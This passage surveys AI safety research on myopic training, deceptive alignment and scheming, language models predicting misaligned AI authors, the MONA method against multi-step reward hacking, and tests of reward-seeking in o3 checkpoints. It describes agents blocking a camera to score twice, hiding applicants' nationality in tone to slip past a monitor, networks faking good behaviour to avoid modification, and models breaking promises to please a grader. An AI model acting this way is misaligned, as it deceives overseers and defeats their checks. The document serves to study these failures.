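A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to one chance in about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student's remarks with silence, though they didn't measure this. GPT-3.5, comparing transcripts, judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

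The experiment confirms that an agent can easily push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would not follow. It doesn't test the claim that plans for nearly maximal reward are simple, since silence was simple for other reasons. Mixtral is not a Bayesian mixture, and nothing in the experiment was dangerous.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the mixture with the learner that asks for help. If the true model is in the leading set, the learner's probability for an action, which is the lowest among the leading models, is never higher than the human's. An agent's divergence from the learner is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so limiting the first also limits the second. In the earlier example, an action that the human would never take has a probability of zero under the learner too, and an agent with any finite limit on its divergence can't take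 it.

The drawback is that when the leading models disagree strongly, every available action may exceed the budget, and the agent has to stop and ask. Malign models that can make an imitator ask many questions could stop such an agent just as often. The proposal is also untested, because nobody knows how to approximate the set of leading models with a real network. The researchers suggest that a group of separately trained networks might be a start, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the group covers every important hypothesis.

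## Networks trained with short-horizon objectives

BoMAI, the universal prior and the imitator that asks for help all assign a weight to each program in an explicit collection, and the arguments about malign hypotheses depend on comparing those weights. A neural network instead has a very large number of numerical parameters, which training changes in small steps to improve its score. A designer therefore can't look up how much weight the network gives to a malign hypothesis, or rank its hypotheses by memory use.

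The universal prior also contains every reasoner from the start, whereas a network contains one only if training builds it. For networks, the question is therefore whether training that scores one answer, step or word at a time could still produce a network that pursues a goal beyond the scored period, or one that simulates someone who does.

### Myopic training and myopic cognition

*Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 forum post, distinguishes myopic training, which scores only the near term, from myopic cognition, which is reasoning that never gives up something now for a later gain. Myopic training may produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it, and the post leaves open exactly what myopic cognition is.

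Its main example is a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode presses it, while one that adds up both episodes doesn't, because the total is −9. The designer wants agents that reliably press the button, because an agent that refrains gives up something now for a larger gain later, as it would in deceiving its trainers.

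If the button appears in training, gradient descent on each episode's reward teaches the network to press it, for the same reason that it discourages an oracle from giving a worse answer now to make later questions easier. But if nothing in training links one episode to the next, far-sighted and short-sighted networks get identical scores, so training doesn't favor either. A commenter defended the odd-looking button because only an environment where episodes affect each other can reveal far-sightedness.

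A far-sighted network might also press the button. Like the schemer that imitates humans to protect its parameters, it could press throughout training to preserve its goal for next year, then stop when training ends. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Because the network already gets the best possible score on the short-term objective, myopic training doesn't correct its long-term reasons for pressing.

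Even a network with myopic cognition might refrain from pressing. Suppose that pressing lowers the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10, and that an agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it thinks it is past step 1,000 with probability $p$, its expected reward from pressing is $1-10p$. It therefore refrains when $p$ is above 10%, even though it cares only about its own reward at the current step. Similarly, a system that can't tell training from real use might keep up a deception because it thinks it could still be in training.

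An agent might also refrain because it expects the agents in other episodes to reason as it does, so that all of them avoid the −10. BoMAI doesn't cooperate in this way, because it rates an action only by what the action causes. Another commenter expected ordinary policy-gradient training, which strengthens the individual actions that earned reward, to teach networks the same habit if their training included such situations. The commenter was less confident about systems that reason at length, because long-term values seemed likely to prevail in them.

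Myopia also doesn't determine what a network's goal is. A network that aims only to leave the button alone in each episode is perfectly myopic and never presses it. The dangerous kind of myopic network aims to do well at training in each episode, whatever that takes. According to the post, this is unlikely because such a goal seems more complicated than most goals that developers train for, and there seems to be no gradual path to it.

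### Whether training favors later goals

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether AI systems would fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. It uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period that training directly pressures a model to care about. Events after that period can't affect the updates, so training never directly rewards a network for caring about them. If the network gives up reward now for the sake of later events, its score falls and training weakens the tendency. Training on month-long tasks would extend the pressure to a month, but not to a century.

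Training on short-horizon objectives should select against goals that reduce reward during training, but this argument doesn't cover goals that have no effect on reward. Suppose developers reward a network for writing software that works. One network might value working software only until the episode ends, while another values it whenever it exists. Both write the same code and earn the same scores, so training doesn't push either network to stop caring about the software when the episode ends. Which network training produces depends on which it reaches more easily, and nobody knows how to work that out.

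*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes two routes to deceptive alignment. In one, the network acquires a rough substitute for the intended goal. Before training corrects this, the network learns enough about the world to work out what training rewards. From then on it scores well on purpose, so training no longer corrects the substitute. In the other, training favors networks that take little information to specify. A simple long-term goal is enough to produce good scores, because the network can work out for itself that scoring well serves that goal.

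Both routes depend on the intended goal being complicated. As an invented example, suppose that for a network that already understands the world, "satisfy human preferences" takes 1,000 bits to specify and a simple long-term goal takes 50. The deceptive network then needs 950 fewer bits to specify its goal. If the intended goal is to predict the next word, it may also take only about 50 bits, and the deceptive network loses that advantage. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider predictors the easiest systems they know of to train towards the intended goal.

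### Language models that predict far-sighted writers

Developers begin by training a language model to predict text. The model reads a document one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability for each possible next token. For a document with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, training reduces

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A language model is pretrained on documents that already exist, so its predictions can't change the tokens that follow. The training objective therefore doesn't reward the model for making later text easier to predict, and its horizon is a single token.

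To predict well, however, the model has to represent whoever wrote the text. If a general's letters follow a year-long campaign, a model that continues the letters well must also continue the campaign they describe. When people use the model to write, each token it outputs becomes part of its next input, so 2,000 predictions, each with a horizon of one token, can add up to a step in someone's long-term plan.

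Hubinger and colleagues consider a myopic predictor, which never makes a worse prediction now to make later ones easier. In their account, it would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its accuracy unless it were predicting an agent that would do so. They regard predicting other AI systems as a major challenge.

The risk grows when people ask a model for something that humans rarely produce. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was most likely played by top humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, asking for a complete solution to the AI alignment problem makes the model more likely to predict what a superintelligent AI would write, perhaps one that wants to manipulate its readers.

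With invented numbers, suppose the predictor starts with a probability of 0.001 that a misaligned AI is the author and 0.999 that a human is. The AI would produce such a document one time in a hundred and a human one time in a million. The odds become

$$\frac{0.001\times 10^{-2}}{0.999\times 10^{-6}}\approx\frac{10}{1}.$$

The predictor now assigns the misaligned AI a probability of about 91% and writes mostly what it predicts that AI would write. For this to happen, the predictor only has to model the possibility that such an AI could exist and might try to do dangerous things. The training data don't have to include examples of such an AI, and the predictor doesn't have to be as capable as one.

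This differs from Dai's alien, which exists inside a hypothesis and gives false predictions to serve its own plans. Here the misaligned author is part of the world being predicted, and the predictor doesn't deliberately falsify its predictions. More training wouldn't necessarily remove the author, because predicting one may be correct.

Hubinger and colleagues looked for a sign of this in GPT-3.5. After the model had written an article on the future of AI, they had it complete the phrase "This article was written by", and it wrote "an AI writer". When the phrase came at the start of the article, the model gave the name Sophia. The evidence is weak, because GPT-3.5 had received further training that may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

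Their main remedy is to have the model predict humans doing difficult work in a world without advanced AI. They also suggest labelling training documents with their real dates and web addresses, so that a request can specify its source more exactly. They concede that without some remedy the method adds no safety, because predicting the future is safe only if misaligned AIs are already unlikely to exist there.

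The predictor also has to represent where its data come from, which brings back the problem of simulators. Hubinger and colleagues think the simplest predictor would consider every process that might be producing its input, much as the universal prior does. Some of these processes are simulations, so they want a predictor that considers only physical sources. A deceptive network may be a compact way to get behavior that looks like this predictor's in training, because it can work out which source to imitate. But it also has to specify how to measure its own goal, which may offset this advantage. They expect that only studying the insides of networks can show how real models handle this problem.

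These arguments concern a model trained only to predict. Hubinger and colleagues were uncertain whether they also apply to a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2023.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Reinforcement learning on long tasks extends the horizon, because the agent gets credit at each step for rewards that come later in the task. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a way to shorten the horizon in *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

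They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers wouldn't want. In a multi-step hack, at least two steps are necessary and no single one is enough. An ordinary agent in state $s_i$ chooses the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. A MONA agent maximises only

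$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

One of the three test settings, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. Suppose pushing in one box takes 10 steps, while blocking the camera and pushing in two takes 30. The totals are then 0.90 and 1.70, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the agent to block the camera. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns no immediate reward. It also earns low approval, because the approval comes from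 a policy that pushes in one box. The agent therefore doesn't learn to do it.

| Setting | What the agent does | Result of ordinary reinforcement learning | Result of MONA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test-driven development | Writes tests for a programming problem, then code that earns reward by passing them | Tests that are easy to pass, and code that does badly on hidden tests | Lower training reward, but better code on the hidden tests |
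| Loan applications | Rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides using only the rewritten version | Hides the nationality in the rewritten text | Decides about as well as it can without the nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Pushes a box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Scores once |

The first two settings used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps per episode. Both training methods received the same rewards at each step. For the programming problems, the researchers trained on 649 examples and ran each method with ten random seeds. They had to tell the model it was a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it, and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

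The loan setting shows a multi-step hack most clearly. The researchers generated the data so that the applicant's nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. Both the ordinarily trained agents and the MONA agents learned to avoid the penalty, but the ordinary agents still scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed.

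The ordinary agents passed the information through their tone. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When she was Welsh, so that the correct decision was to accept, the agent praised her very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers made her English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the same way. They think the original model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this shaped what the agent learned.

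The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. When the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval, the hidden messages returned. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summary. The overseer has to base its approval on whether a plan looks good in advance.

MONA also reduces performance. In the loan experiment, agents trained with MONA earned less reward than those trained without it, though the latter got their extra reward from information they weren't supposed to use. The loss is larger when a surprising plan is good, as with AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players at first thought was a blunder. An overseer who can't see the point of such a move won't approve it. For this reason, and because today's systems can do only limited harm, Farquhar and colleagues don't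 recommend MONA for current models. MONA also doesn't stop one-step hacks, such as code that checks for the expected test cases and returns stored answers.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports results for a version of that setting in which a neural network learns the task. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never hacked it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath took these figures from data DeepMind had released and didn't repeat the full training. In Heath's own small experiments, which replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, the best agent never hacked the reward but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it had probably learned too little to do either. The result leaves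 open whether a learned overseer stays safe after full training.

MONA shortened the horizon of the training signal, which removed a behaviour that the longer horizon had produced. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent, unlike an ordinary agent, has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The proof concerns what the objective rewards, and they say that a trained network may still carry out multi-step hacks for other reasons, such as a character that its developers instilled.

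The experiments don't test for goals that extend past the episode, because every hack in them yields its reward before the episode ends. If a network had such a goal, the overseer's approval would restrict it only in the way that the operator's score restricts a reasoner inside BoMAI. The network would have to pick plans that look good to the overseer, but it could choose among those plans to serve its goal.

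### Tests of what trained models pursue

An agent that wants reward may have a short horizon or a long one. In Carlsmith's terms, a "reward-on-the-episode seeker" cares only about reward for the current episode, while a model that wants to maximise its reward over all time counts as a schemer if it performs well in training in order to get power later. The forum post *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* describes another long-horizon agent, a model that treats reward to any model with its weights as reward to itself.

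An agent that breaks into an outside system during a test only to find out how the scorer works can do serious damage while the task lasts, but it has no reason to prepare for anything afterwards. An agent with a long-horizon goal would have a reason to behave well now and wait, so the absence of damage during a task would be weak evidence that it is safe.

Some tests measure what a model does when given a long-term goal. *SchemeArena* (2026) gives an agent a short-term goal and a long-term goal, with the long-term goal either stated in the prompt or only implied by constraints, incentives and context. The scenarios leave out any hints about pursuing the goal covertly, so that they don't suggest scheming. Such tests can show whether a model will scheme for a goal it has been given. They are only an analogy for whether short-horizon training would create a long-term goal, because the tests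 supply the goal in the prompt.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested how much a model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

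The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as academic papers and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to complete the task. They ran about 300 trials in each condition.

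| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version kept or broke its promise largely according to what it believed the grader wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. In 14 tests of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, the later versions again sided more with the grader. Their responses to other authorities, including a fictional EU law, changed much less, so training hadn't simply made the model more obedient.

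The researchers put the beliefs into training documents because a model may recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred. The researchers also checked the method on the open model gpt-oss-120b and on a version of it that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit its tests. On average, the original model shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, and the retrained version shifted 86.

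This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model that represents its grader and acts on that representation, as a deceptively aligned network would also have to do. It is not evidence of a goal that extends past the episode. Højmark and colleagues explain that a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. Their measurement does not distinguish these motives. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up list of research questions, they say the strongest reason to expect reward-seeking models to resist correction is that a model may please its overseers now to accomplish something later.

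The same method could help separate the two motives. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that its scores will still change its parameters, and another copy that they no longer will. A model that values approval for its own sake should pursue it in both cases, while a model that seeks approval only to avoid modification should stop once it believes its scores have no effect. This test would still not show how far ahead the model's goal extends, because avoiding modification would help with a goal for tomorrow as well as one for the next century. To measure that, researchers would need choices like the button, where taking a reward now makes the model lose something at a known later time, and a model that didn't recognise the choice as a test.
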